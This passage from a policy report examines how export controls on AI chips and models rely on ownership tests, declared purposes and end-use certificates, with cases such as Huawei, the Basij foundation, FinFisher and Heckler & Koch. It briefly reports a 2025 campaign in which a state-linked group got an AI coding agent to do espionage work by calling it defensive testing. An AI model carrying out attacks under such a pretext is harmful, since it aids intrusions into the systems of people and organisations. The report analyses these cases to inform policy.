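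All three had obtained legal advice that the property was not, or did not appear to be, blocked. In the GVA and IPI cases, the advice relied on Kerimov's holding less than 50 per cent. IPI also had a written assurance that the investor wasn't acting for anyone under sanctions. This did not protect them, because OFAC found that they knew or should have known from their own dealings who was really making the decisions.

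A supplier dealing with a foundation for the first time has less to fear from these cases than the sums suggest, because all three involved people with inside knowledge. They do show that a correct answer about ownership is no defence for someone who knows it is misleading. As a side effect, cautious suppliers will probably turn away any foundation with a Chinese donor, because refusing costs less than investigating. BIS has no general test of control like OFAC's, though the EAR's broad definition of knowledge partly serves the same purpose.

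### The Basij Cooperative Foundation

In October 2018 the United States sanctioned a network of at least 20 Iranian companies and financial institutions known as Bonyad Taavon Basij, or the Basij Cooperative Foundation. The Basij is a paramilitary force under Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Vast Iranian Financial Network* (2018), the foundation gave Basij members housing and financial support and used shell companies to hide the Basij's control of businesses worth billions of dollars. An outsider who checked the welfare work would have found that it was real.

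In one branch of the network, the foundation owned a bank, Mehr Eqtesad, which had an investment company. The investment company owned an engineering firm that specialised in refuelling equipment. The engineering firm bought a second investment company, which bought Iran's leading zinc and lead business. That business owned Calcimin, which held four mineral producers, including a zinc smelter on the island of Qeshm.

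A foreign manufacturer selling a furnace to the smelter would have been eight steps away from the Basij, the paramilitary force at the top. Most of the steps ran through companies, so someone who patiently bought corporate records might have traced much of the chain. But a search for shareholders would probably have stopped at the foundation, one step short of the Basij.

The Treasury avoided the problem by using a broader legal ground. It sanctioned the foundation and most of the companies as "owned or controlled by" the organisation above them, so it didn't have to specify ownership or control, and it gave no percentages. It sanctioned others, such as Bank Mellat and the country's largest steelmaker, for providing financial support, which requires neither. These are official findings, not court judgments, and they rest on information that a furnace manufacturer cannot get.

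In January 2021 the U.S. Treasury sanctioned two more large Iranian bodies of this kind, AQR and EIKO, which it tied to the country's Supreme Leader. It wrote that these two, a previously sanctioned foundation and a Revolutionary Guards company were together said to control more than half of the Iranian economy.

### Who controls Huawei?

The Chinese telecommunications company Huawei shows that formal ownership can differ greatly from control, even if no one is hiding anything. A trade union committee holds almost 99 per cent of its registered shares. Balding and Clarke (2019) argued in *Who Owns Huawei?* that the employees clearly don't own the company, and that if the union works as unions generally do in China, where they are public bodies, Huawei "may be deemed effectively state-owned". Huawei called a press conference to rebut the paper, as Li reported in the South China Morning Post.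 Clarke has since conceded that the point about the state was hypothetical.

The legal scholar Hawes gives a less dramatic explanation in *Why is Huawei So Strange?* In 1997, Shenzhen required firms with employee shares to place those shares under a committee. The committee wasn't a legal person and couldn't register as a shareholder, so the rules required the firm's union to register in its place. On this account, the union holds the shares in name only and makes no decisions.

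Huawei's employees hold what the company has called phantom shares, which pay part of the profits. Employees can't sell these shares, and the company buys them back when an employee leaves. More than 86,000 employees elect a commission of 115 representatives, which elects the board. This resembles a cooperative, but votes go by share, and senior staff probably hold more shares. Hawes also presumes that 32 of the 115 seats go to senior managers automatically. The founder, Ren Zhengfei, can veto certain major decisions.

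A supplier would therefore identify the union if it asked who the registered owner was, the employees if it asked who got the profits, and Ren and his senior managers if it asked who made the decisions. Hawes finds no evidence that the state owns Huawei or chooses its managers, but he adds that this doesn't prove the company is independent of the government. His account of the union seems stronger than the state-ownership reading because it rests on a specific local rule rather than an assumption about what unions usually do.

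BIS never had to settle the argument, because it put Huawei itself on the Entity List in 2019. The same uncertainty would matter more for an unlisted company, because the answer might decide whether a sale goes ahead.

Hawes also describes how Huawei, in its early years as a private firm, paid a state enterprise to register it as a collective so that customers would assume it had official backing and pay their bills. Surveys from the early 1990s found that between 50 and 80 per cent of Chinese "collective enterprises" were really private, and their owners' reasons included tax, credit and political protection. An odd legal form is weak evidence of evasion of export controls because firms have so many other reasons to adopt one.

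### Publishing to everyone or sharing with members

A crude test of control would make many computing foundations look suspicious. The Linux Foundation, an American non-profit, supports the Linux operating system and widely used AI software such as PyTorch. Companies from many countries pay for membership and sit on its boards, and Huawei has been a member. But the foundation mainly publishes software, and the EAR has an exclusion for published material, so a barred company does not need a foundation to obtain that software on its behalf.

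The risk lies with an organisation that obtains unpublished weights and shares them only with its members. If a cooperative of twenty research institutes licensed Alder's closed model and gave each member a copy, the exclusion wouldn't apply, because nobody would have published the weights.

The 50 per cent threshold measures the wrong thing here. It roughly tests whether barred firms could direct the customer, which makes sense for servers, because a member with one vote in twenty can't order the cooperative to ship its servers to Shenzhen. But that member can take a complete copy of the model without depriving the other nineteen of theirs. For weights, one barred member with full access is about as bad as eleven, although barred ownership is 5 per cent in the first case and 55 per cent in the second. Alder would learn more by asking who will be able to download the files.

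Sharing hosted access is less dangerous, because Alder can close the cooperative's account and no member ever holds the weights.

BIS's November 2026 rule on rented computing power is better suited to this problem because it covers power provided "to or for" Chinese-owned companies, according to Morrison Foerster's summary. The words "or for" could plausibly cover a Geneva foundation that rents chips on behalf of a Shenzhen group, even though the foundation is headquartered in Switzerland and has no parent company. The chip supplier would still have to know about the arrangement.

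### Moving the headquarters

An organisation can also change how a rule classifies it by moving to another country. RISC-V is an open standard for the basic instructions a processor carries out, and anyone may design a chip around it. The American foundation that maintained the standard re-established itself in Switzerland in 2020, after members worried that trade disputes could disrupt their work. The move was lawful and had little effect on how export controls applied. The standard was already public, so the EAR didn't cover it, and the rules on finished chips apply wherever the foundation is based. Political suspicion continued, and in 2023 several members of Congress called for limits on American work on RISC-V that could benefit China.

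Manus tried something similar from the Chinese side by moving to Singapore before its sale to Meta. The sale had already closed when China's planning agency ordered the parties to undo it on 27 April 2026, according to the law firm O'Melveny's note *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). This was the first time China had used its foreign-investment security rules to unwind a completed deal.

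The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. It referred to Meta's acquisition of the Manus "project" without naming a particular company, which O'Melveny takes as a hint that the authorities were focusing on the underlying Chinese business rather than its corporate form. Officials had also considered export controls on technology, but O'Melveny points out that those would not have let them reverse a change of ownership.

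Manus's relocation exposes a weakness in tests based on headquarters, though nobody has shown that the company moved in order to supply a barred recipient. An American supplier that asked only where Manus was based would have been truthfully told Singapore. China's planning agency considered where the technology and the founders had come from, which a company can't change by moving, but this approach gives businesses much less warning of how they will be treated.

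Meta had already integrated Manus's operations by the time of the April order, O'Melveny notes. When the deal fell through that August, Manus's original shareholders, including the Chinese technology group Tencent, bought it back from Meta, according to Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026). Returning the shares could not undo what Meta's engineers had learned in the meantime.

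## What can a declared purpose hide?

A customer can be open about its owners and still mislead a supplier about how it plans to use a product. Many export rules depend on that use. For example, a company might need no licence to sell servers to a hospital, but need one to sell identical servers to a missile laboratory in the same city.

Governments and suppliers make allowances for uses they want to go ahead, usually medicine, academic research, ordinary commerce and defence against hackers. When BIS announced its November 2026 rule on rented computing power, it repeated the US commitment to spreading American technology "for legitimate commercial purposes". Evidence of a customer's purpose is hard to find, and for AI it is often only a sentence the customer wrote.

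### Why the use of an AI system is hard to check

For some dual-use goods, declared purposes work fairly well. Thiodiglycol is used to make both ballpoint-pen ink and mustard gas. If a factory buys ten tonnes to make ink, an inspector can compare the ink it sold with the chemical it used up, and the factory has to explain any missing tonnes.

The same server can rank videos in the morning and train a language model in the afternoon. Only the software changes, and the owner of the building may not be able to see it. Computing also doesn't use up the chip or leave a physical by-product to measure. BIS justifies its controls on computing power by citing uses such as weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation, all of which can run on the same kind of machine as a shopping site.

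Models raise the same problem. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Anthropic reported that a preview of its most advanced model had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. A defender who wants to repair such flaws and an attacker who wants to use them to break in can send the model the same request. Their actions differ only after they have the answer, when the provider can no longer see what they are doing.

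Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state got the company's coding agent to carry out much of an espionage campaign by presenting the work as defensive security testing. The claim was easy to make, and the agent had little besides the operators' own words to judge it by.

Even a true declaration may not settle whether a supply is safe. The customer who used resold access to Claude to draft a grant application on orthopoxviruses was, as far as anyone knows, really doing research. But the word "research" is too broad to show what the work was or whom it was for, and those were the facts that mattered.

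### The licence requirement for data centres

Section 744.24 of the EAR, which took effect on 19 November 2026, is the most detailed American attempt to control AI computing according to how it is used. BIS issued it but says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it.

The rule controls the chips and does not treat renting out a computer as an export. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips are for a data centre that will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the companies' ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. The embargoed countries include Russia and Iran, but the rule is mainly about China.

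The requirement applies wherever the data centre is. It also covers what BIS calls "direct or indirect access", so it still applies if the Chinese company uses the data centre through a reseller, although the reseller may well make the company harder to detect.

BIS will review applications case by case. An applicant can argue that its customer has a harmless purpose, but officials don't have to accept the argument.

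### How much computing power is "significant"?

The rule applies above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs up to about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,832. It runs at half that speed on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same.

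The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP equals roughly 760 H100s, at 15,832 each, or 95 servers with eight chips each. Only about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s are needed to reach it, because each has a TPP of around 36,000.

This is a small amount of computing power by the standards of the leading developers. At full speed, 758 H100s would need about four years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold that BIS once set for controlling model weights. But that many chips can still be useful. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model in 2024, on a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. That many chip-hours would take about five months on 758 H100s. V3 is now well behind the best models, but a company can use rented chips to run a better model that someone else has trained. The weights of Kimi K3, at one byte per parameter, fit into the memory of five eight-chip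 H100 servers, so 95 servers could hold up to 19 copies.

A Chinese company that stays below the threshold needs no licence under § 744.24, whatever it does with the chips. Other end-use controls, such as those on weapons, still apply.

An operator can't avoid the requirement by splitting a customer's chips between two halls of the same network. Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centres", which share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them as a unified whole. A digital connection is enough to link them. The firm considers this one of the main points on which companies should send BIS comments, and it suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the computing they sell to Chinese-owned customers separate from the rest.

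It's less obvious how to count several customers in one building. BIS writes of computing power supplied to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster writes of "companies". A data centre that rents 100 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese firms is over the threshold if the firms are counted together, as a cautious operator would do, but far below it if they are counted separately.

The opposite problem arises when one customer uses several operators. A company might rent 500 H100s from each of two unconnected data centres. Neither supplies enough to cross the threshold, and neither has any particular reason to know about the other rental.

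### When the use changes later

A declared purpose can be true on the day of the sale and false a year later. The rule addresses this by covering changes of use as well as new shipments.

Alder, the hypothetical Californian server maker, sells 150 H100 servers to a data-centre company in Santiago, which uses them to serve Chilean banks. Alder needs no licence. A year later, the Chilean company rents 100 of the servers to a group in Shenzhen. The group now has 800 chips with a combined TPP of about 12.7 million, so the rule applies.

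The change of use counts as an in-country transfer even though the servers have not moved, so BIS can regulate it. The owner or operator of the data centre has to get the licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the company that has the chips played no part in the original export. Alder is not liable if it did not know about the plan.

The EAR still applies to the Chilean company even though the server containing the American chip was built in Taiwan. The EAR often exempts foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but Morrison Foerster notes that this exemption isn't available here.

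If the company had rented out 90 servers instead of 100, the total would have been about 11.4 million and the company would not have needed a licence. It would then have had to watch for the customer asking for a few more servers.

### Who counts as a Chinese customer?

Section 744.24 extends the ultimate-parent test from companies that buy chips to those that rent them, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen group now counts as Chinese in both cases.

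BIS expects checks that go further than the licence requirement. Data centres and chip exporters must look into "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the countries concerned. An operator would therefore need to find out that a Singaporean customer has a 30 per cent Chinese shareholder, although a stake of that size would not normally give the customer a Chinese parent. If that customer wants 2,000 chips for a vaguely described research project, the shareholding gives the operator a reason to ask who the research is for.

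### Ninety days for existing services

Some data centres were already renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese-owned companies when the rule appeared. If they want to continue, they have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a licence. Under BIS's wording, applying by then is not enough. Those that continue without a licence "face future export restrictions".

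The threat is about future supplies, presumably because the existing chips are already abroad and many arrived when no licence was needed. It may still work, since a data centre that can't buy new chips will soon fall behind its competitors.

Lawyers disagree with BIS about whether remote access was legal before its interim final rule. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a note by the law firm Wiley, cites BIS's old advisory opinions and states that, before the rule, US export controls did not stop data centres from giving remote access to customers in places where the chips could not be sent. Morrison Foerster writes that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments. An operator that applies for a licence now may therefore worry that it is admitting to a past violation, which could discourage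 it from disclosing existing arrangements. BIS would probably learn more if it promised not to penalise operators for rentals that they reasonably thought were lawful.

### Controls that ignore the stated purpose

Other parts of the same rule, which also removed the unused listing for model weights, show how BIS can avoid relying on what customers say about their plans.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil because, according to BIS, these countries have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). An exporter needs a licence to supply a Malaysian university that wants chips for weather forecasting, just as it does to supply a cloud company with customers in Shenzhen. There is an exception for buyers with headquarters, or an ultimate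 parent, in the United States, provided that the exporters file monthly reports. This exception depends on who the buyer is rather than what the buyer is doing.

The Commerce Secretary can extend this treatment to countries beyond the five. BIS also warns that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the US export control system.

The rule also makes it harder for a chip designer to rely on its own description of its product. When a factory makes an advanced processor for a designer that BIS has not approved, BIS presumes that the chip is for data centres and needs the strictest treatment. The factory must rebut that presumption before it can treat the chip as something else. Morrison Foerster explains that the new rule leaves fewer ways to do so if the designer or its parent company is in certain countries. A designer that describes its product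 honestly may lose time and business, but BIS no longer has to prove that an innocent-sounding description is false.

Once BIS adds a company to the Entity List, the company's stated purpose matters even less. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company under investigation for diversion, and six other entities from Southeast Asia on 23 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to sell them controlled chips, even if it believes everything they say about their customers.

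### The exception for recommender systems

Section 744.24 contains one exception based purely on use. The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", and BIS gives those of online retailers and social media companies as examples. A recommender system predicts which product a shopper will buy or which video a viewer will watch, and arranges the page accordingly.

BIS doesn't name any beneficiaries, but they probably include ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and Alibaba, which runs shopping sites in several countries. Both have large audiences outside China and good reasons to serve them from nearby data centres. The operators of those data centres benefit too, because they can keep the customers. However, the exception appears to lift only the data-centre requirement. A Malaysian operator that wants to buy more chips for a recommender would still seem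 to need a licence, because Malaysia is one of the five countries.

BIS justifies the exception by saying that recommender systems "do not pose the same national security threat" as other uses. This is plausible for a system that suggests shoes, but less so for social media, where a recommender determines what hundreds of millions of people see and BIS itself lists "weaponized disinformation" among the threats that justify the rule. The exception makes more sense if the worry is about computing power that produces new capabilities, such as finding software flaws or designing weapons, since ranking videos doesn't produce them.

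The harder problem is that the likely beneficiaries also develop language models. Alibaba makes Qwen, and ByteDance has its own models. A company can therefore have a real recommender system and a strong motive to use the same chips for language models.

Suppose a Chinese group rents 2,000 H100s in Singapore to recommend videos. Fewer people watch at night, so half the chips sit idle for eight hours. If the group uses those 1,000 chips to train a language model every night, it gets about 2.9 million chip-hours in a year, slightly more than DeepSeek reported using to train V3. Stopping and restarting each day would be inconvenient, but developers routinely save a model's progress and resume later. The contract, the customer and the machines would stay the same, and the declared purpose would still be true for most of the day.

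The group would need a licence for this because the chips used at night are above the threshold and training a language model falls outside the declared purpose of recommending videos. The data centre might never find out.

### What would count as proof?

The exception covers a particular use, and the licence requirement returns if that use changes. A company relying on the exception would therefore need evidence of how the chips are used throughout the rental, as well as what the customer said at the start.

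The easiest check is whether the number of chips makes sense for the declared purpose. A retailer with two million customers doesn't need 10,000 H100s to recommend products to them. The operator can ask how many requests the service handles and how much computing each one takes, and an engineer can tell whether the answer is roughly right. This will catch a customer that has invented a recommendation system or wildly inflated its needs, but not one that asks for 2,000 chips when it needs 1,200.

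The pattern of chip use may also help to check a declared purpose. Making recommendations takes many short calculations, and their number rises and falls with the number of people online. Training a large language model tends to keep hundreds or thousands of chips busy together for weeks. But companies also train recommender systems, and newer ones often use the same basic design as language models. A long training job is therefore a reason to question the customer, who may have a legitimate explanation.

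What the operator can see also depends on what it sells. An operator that runs the software for the customer may know which program is using each server, but one that rents out whole machines may see only the electricity they draw and the amount of data going in and out. Many customers prefer whole machines because they don't want a supplier looking at their code, and most of them are only protecting trade secrets.

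So an outsider can disprove an implausible claim more easily than confirm a plausible one. The exception probably works well for a retailer that has no AI laboratory and rents a sensible number of chips. It works least well for the large technology groups, which may well be its biggest users.

Morrison Foerster also asks how the exception fits with the 90-day deadline. BIS mentions the exception directly after the deadline, which suggests that an existing recommender service doesn't need a licence to continue. An operator that takes this view should still be sure what the chips are used for, because if it has accepted the customer's word and they are really training language models, it will miss the deadline without noticing.

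### Selling H200s to China

The recommender exception concerns chips outside China. When BIS moved to case-by-case review in January 2026 for some chips going to customers in China, it attached a long list of conditions. The main one of these chips is Nvidia's H200, which has the same processing performance as the H100 but more and faster memory.

Some of the conditions apply to the chip itself, which qualifies only if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200, with a TPP of about 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second, is within both limits, while the B200 is not. An independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the specifications before export.

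Other conditions protect American customers. The exporter must show that US supply is sufficient and that making chips for China won't take factory capacity from products for the US market. The total processing power of a given product shipped to China can't exceed half of the total shipped to US customers. BIS can check much of this from sales records.

The remaining conditions concern what happens after delivery. The chips must not be used for military or intelligence purposes, and the buyer must have security procedures, including checks on its own customers to keep unauthorised users from renting the chips remotely. These conditions matter most for diversion, but American officials are least able to verify them, because a laboratory test can measure an H200's speed but can't show who will use it in China.

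A Chinese cloud company could make its end-use promise in good faith and still fail to keep it. Its customers may include a university department that does military research under a civilian name, or a small firm acting for somebody else. The American exporter would have to rely on the cloud company to notice such customers, and the cloud company has little to gain from looking closely.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* criticises the policy of licensing H200 sales to China, partly because it "creates ambiguity and enforcement challenges". One source of ambiguity is that an H200 found in China may now have arrived under a licence, so an investigator has to match it to a particular sale. When no H200 could lawfully go there, finding one was strong evidence of smuggling.

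A false declaration is also harder to remedy when the chips are in China. BIS can refuse further licences to a buyer there that lied about its H200s, but it can't cut off access to the chips, as a data centre in Singapore could for a tenant. If the only consideration were how well the purpose can be checked, the United States would have more reason to be lenient about rentals abroad than about sales to China, but it reviews both case by case.

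Another possible reason to allow the sales is to keep China dependent on American chips. Rhodium Group describes a camp in Washington that wants this and argues that tighter controls would only speed up China's efforts to make its own. This argument doesn't depend on buyers telling the truth about what they do. Its supporters accept that some chips may serve purposes they dislike, but think the sales are worthwhile anyway.

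Nobody appears to have published a reliable total of the H200s that reached China under licence in 2026. A licence permits a sale but doesn't show that one took place, and Rhodium Group describes Beijing as trying to do without American chips. Rhodium's forecasts don't provide a total either. One assumes that Washington withdraws the H200 licences, but it also assumes stricter action against smuggling and remote access, so it doesn't isolate the H200s' contribution.

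### Why have exceptions at all?

The events of June 2026 suggest that applying the same restriction to everyone, without exceptions, would also block harmless uses. The US government's order to Anthropic made no distinction between uses, so a Canadian drafting a lease lost access to Fable 5 just as a foreign spy would.

The people whom the controls are meant to protect may be among those who lose out. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to the best models is becoming part of national cyber defence. They describe a test by British and American government institutes in which AI models had to work their way through a simulated corporate network. Kimi K3, the open Chinese model, completed the attack once in ten attempts. The strongest closed models completed it six or seven times in ten. No export control will stop an attacker from downloading Kimi K3, so a hospital in an allied country has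 good reason to want a stronger model to look for weaknesses in its own network first.

This is a good argument for giving defenders access, though the test overstates how much help they would get. The institutes had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so an ordinary customer would get less help from them. Woodward and Rogoyski also accept that basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions. A hospital that hasn't installed last year's updates should probably do that before seeking access to the best American model.

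One alternative is to approve users by name, as the Commerce Department did when it exempted more than 100 American institutions from the June order. Officials can investigate a named hospital, and the hospital has a reputation to lose. But they can do this only for organisations they have heard of, and a small clinic or a new security company may wait a long time for approval. An exception for a declared purpose covers such users immediately, but it also covers anyone willing to claim the same purpose.

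A limit on the quantity of computing power can exempt many harmless users without anyone having to rely on their stated purpose. A Chinese start-up renting 50 H100s in Chile is below the § 744.24 threshold, and so is a research group renting 200. The recommender exception is for commercial users whose needs are harmless but very large, and there are few enough of them that officials could examine them closely.

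Quantity is a much poorer guide to purpose for models. A defender may need thousands of requests to check a company's software, while an attacker may need only one good answer. A developer that wants to support medical research could offer a charity hosted access without sharing the weights. The developer would still have to trust what the charity said about its plans, but could check whether the charity's requests were related to medicine.

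## Why do end-use certificates fail?

An end-use certificate gives suppliers and governments a customer's signed statement of who will use an item, where and for what, usually with a promise not to pass it on. Arms exporters have relied on these certificates for decades, and exporters of AI chips collect similar ones. The most detailed court record of how these certificates fail concerns rifles, and no court case appears to have involved a certificate for model weights.

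### From the form to the licence

Suppose Kestrel, the hypothetical Chilean front company, orders 64 of Alder's servers. Alder's compliance staff fill in a form with the type and number of servers and the standard promises, then send it down the chain of sellers. Kestrel's director adds the address of a data centre in Santiago, writes "commercial cloud services" as the intended use and signs. By signing, Kestrel promises not to use the servers for weapons, and not to resell or reexport them without permission.

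The seller may write most of an end-use certificate, even though it is supposed to be the buyer's statement. For weapons exports, an authority in the buyer's government normally signs the certificate, which makes it look more trustworthy.

Most of the people who read the certificate will never see Kestrel's building. Alder's compliance officer reads the certificate first and compares it with the order. If the sale needs a licence, an official at BIS reads it too. Avellar and Grunewald list the documents a reviewer can compare with it, such as the invoice, the purchase order and the shipment details filed with the US government.

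Licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China have stricter requirements. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, exporters must identify and document users further down the supply chain, restrict resale and disclose who is expected to use the chips remotely.

The EAR prohibits false statements to BIS, whether made directly or through another person. Kestrel's director could therefore break US law without ever dealing with a US official. But enforcement depends on someone discovering the lie, which usually happens after the servers are gone.

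### Forged papers and invented customers

A buyer can forge a signature or copy a real company's letterhead. Avellar and Grunewald rate checks of export documents as low in effectiveness, partly for this reason. They think such checks alone would work only against evaders of low to moderate sophistication.

Forged certificates are also the easiest false certificates to expose, because Alder can look up the supposed signatory independently and call to ask whether they signed. A careful evader therefore has good reason to get a real signature, which a front company's own director can provide.

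Prosecutors in Munich allege that the spyware company FinFisher invented a customer. Its FinSpy software takes over a phone and lets the operator record calls, read chats and track the owner. From 1 January 2015, companies needed a licence to export such software from the EU. According to the prosecutors' statement, quoted in WorldECR's *Four indicted in Germany for violating export controls on surveillance software* (2023), the managers then routed sales to many non-EU countries through a Bulgarian company on paper, but still ran the business from Munich.

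Later that month, the company allegedly signed a €5.04 million contract to supply Turkey. The contract named the Bulgarian company as the seller and a "General Directorate for Customs Control" in Ankara as the recipient. Prosecutors say that no such directorate existed and that the real customer was the Turkish secret service.

A licensing official could probably have found this out in an afternoon, but the managers allegedly exported without a licence, so no official had reason to read the contract. The licence requirement applied throughout the EU, so moving the sale to Bulgaria did not remove it, although the move made the deal look like someone else's responsibility.

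Evidence of the deal came from the software rather than the paperwork. In the summer of 2017, the spyware FinSpy appeared on a fake campaign website for the Turkish opposition. Experts concluded that this version dated from after the licence requirement began, according to *Illegal Spyware Exports* by GFF, a German civil-liberties group. In June 2019, the German government confirmed that it had issued no export permits for such software since 2015. GFF and three other organisations filed a criminal complaint the following month.

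Investigators searched the company's offices in 2020 and later seized its accounts. The company filed for insolvency in March 2022. Prosecutors charged four former executives on 3 May 2023, according to *After criminal complaint by civil society organizations* (2023) by the human-rights group ECCHR, another complainant. Neither group reports a trial or verdict, so the route through Bulgaria remains an allegation.

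### A true signature on a false statement

From 2005, the German arms manufacturer Heckler & Koch sold rifles and submachine guns for Mexico's police. Its only customer there was part of the Mexican defence ministry, which resold the weapons to the country's states. Germany's Foreign Office expected human-rights abuses in some states, so the end-use certificates listed the states whose police would get the weapons. Normally they would have named only the country.

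The certificates were genuine, but the lists of states were false. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) reviewed the case on appeal. According to its judgment, BGH (2021), people working for the seller prompted Mexican authorities to draw up the lists, which left out the states that worried the Foreign Office. In January 2007, a team leader at the company and its sales agent planned to tell the Mexican buyer which states to name.

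Between May 2006 and June 2009, weapons and accessories worth €3.73 million went to Mexican states that had been deliberately left off the end-use certificates. If a German official had phoned the Mexican signatory to check, the signatory would presumably have confirmed that everything was in order.

One licence relied on a certificate for a cancelled contract for 2,020 rifles. The team leader pursued the export licence after the buyer had withdrawn. New contracts followed, with certificates that named no particular states. He kept these from the German authorities because they would not have approved such a vague destination. The company shipped 1,000 of the rifles in May 2006. According to BGH (2024), 928 of them reached two states the Foreign Office considered problematic.

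The courts then had to decide what the certificates legally restricted. The licences mentioned only Mexico. The trial court in Stuttgart held that the list of states was a condition for getting a licence but not part of the licence, and the BGH accepted that reading in 2021. Under that reading, the licences allowed the exports because the weapons had gone to Mexico.

The BGH also held that a licence obtained by deception remains valid until the authorities withdraw it. The court therefore could not convict the exporters of unlicensed export under the War Weapons Control Act. The two convictions rested on Germany's stricter Foreign Trade and Payments Act, which treats an export under a licence obtained by deception like an unlicensed export.

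The Stuttgart court gave a former sales manager a suspended sentence of 22 months and a clerk one of 17 months. It acquitted three others, as DW's *Heckler & Koch to pay for illegal arms sales to Mexico* (2021) reports. It also ordered Heckler & Koch to forfeit €3,730,044. The company fought part of that order until March 2024, when Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) dismissed the rest of its appeal.

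ECCHR, in *Explosive Verdict in Germany* (2021), argued that the ruling exposed deadly gaps in arms export controls. One of these gaps looks like a drafting problem, because officials who approve a sale on the basis of a particular promise can try to write that promise into the licence. The BGH left open whether German law would have let them limit a licence to certain Mexican states. A chip licence that named only a country and listed the approved users in an attachment might lead to a similar dispute, although an American court would apply different law.

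### A statement that stops being true

Suppose instead that Kestrel is an honest company. Its director signs the certificate in good faith in March, and Kestrel installs the servers in Santiago. In October it runs short of money and sells half of them to a stranger. The certificate was true when Alder and BIS relied on it, and their files don't show the sale.

Kestrel has broken its promise not to resell, and the sale itself may need a licence, but BIS may never find out. Avellar and Grunewald explain that BIS has records of the quantities on licence applications and export filings. Those records give a total of past shipments but don't show what is in a building today. The EAR's general record-keeping rule doesn't require customers to keep inventory logs.

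BIS requires such logs and six-monthly reports from data centres it has approved in advance under its Validated End User programme. This is better than relying on a two-year-old form because a company that has moved its servers has to keep lying, but the same company still writes both the certificate and the reports.

A computing service's customers also change after it buys the chips. A Chinese cloud company buying H200s in January can name the remote users it expects, but not the ones who will sign up in June, so its original disclosure goes out of date even if it screens every new customer properly.

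### A promise that nobody can enforce abroad

BIS can test a certificate with an end-use check, in which US officials visit the buyer before or after a shipment. In the early 2020s it made roughly 1,000 to 1,500 checks a year, covering every kind of controlled item, from machine tools to aircraft parts, in dozens of countries.

AI chips alone could require far more inspections. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, some researchers estimated that the new licensing policy would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s, enough to fill about 125,000 eight-chip servers. Inspectors can see thousands of servers in one visit to a large data centre, so they would need far fewer than 125,000 visits, but they would have to return to check that the servers were still there.

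American officials also need the host government's consent to carry out a check, and China's commerce ministry has sometimes delayed or refused it. In October 2022, BIS announced that if a government prevented a check for 60 days, BIS would start putting the company on its Unverified List, which restricts exports to it. After another 60 days, BIS would start moving the company to the Entity List. China then allowed some checks, so the threat seems to have partly worked. However, an innocent company can still lose its American supplies because Chinese officials refused a check.

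Even a successful visit may reveal little about how the chips are used, because an inspector can confirm that every H200 is in its rack without learning who logs in to use it.

A larger budget would let BIS make more visits, but it would not give inspectors permission to enter a building in Shenzhen. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027. Avellar and Grunewald expect that amount would still leave it short of resources, and they note that its technology is outdated.

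### A seller who would rather not know

A certificate gives the seller something to show investigators if a sale goes wrong, so the seller may have reason to collect one and avoid questions that might discredit it. If Alder's salesman suspects that Kestrel has no data centre, he could lose his commission by going to Santiago to check.

The EAR is meant to remove this temptation. A seller who sees warning signs has a duty to ask about them, and can't escape it by "self-blinding", or avoiding information that it would otherwise receive. A signed certificate does not protect a seller who does this. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of a company that tells its sales staff to discourage customers from talking about the intended end use.

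It is hard to prove that someone chose not to learn the truth about an order. In the Heckler & Koch case, the clerk and the sales agent had exchanged messages several times a week. The courts found that the clerk and the sales manager each expected the lists of states to be wrong and accepted it. They convicted the manager because he had a duty to stop his subordinates and let them continue. Without such messages, prosecutors may be able to show only that a seller asked very little about a profitable order.

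Officials may also accept a certificate because it is convenient. A parliamentary question in the Bundestag repeated a claim from the documentary *Tödliche Exporte* ("Deadly Exports") that Germany's economics ministry had told Heckler & Koch it could expect a licence if Chiapas, Chihuahua, Jalisco and Guerrero were removed from the certificates. If this is true, officials had a strong reason to doubt the lists they then received. The courts, however, found that the licensing authorities had trusted the lists.

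### Why more paperwork may add little

A government that discovers a false certificate may well ask for another document or signature. This helps only if the new check draws on different information.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that customers make 1,000 false claims and that each of three checks catches half of the false claims it examines. If the checks are independent, 500 false claims pass the first check, 250 pass the second, and 125, or 12.5 per cent of the original total, pass all three.

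Suppose a supplier, a bank and a licensing official all check the same end-use certificates for the same inconsistencies, and each would catch half of 1,000 false claims. A certificate that satisfies one of them satisfies all three, so 500 false claims get through. A fourth reader would make no difference. If the supplier replaced one of these readings with an independent check that also caught half, only 250 would get through.

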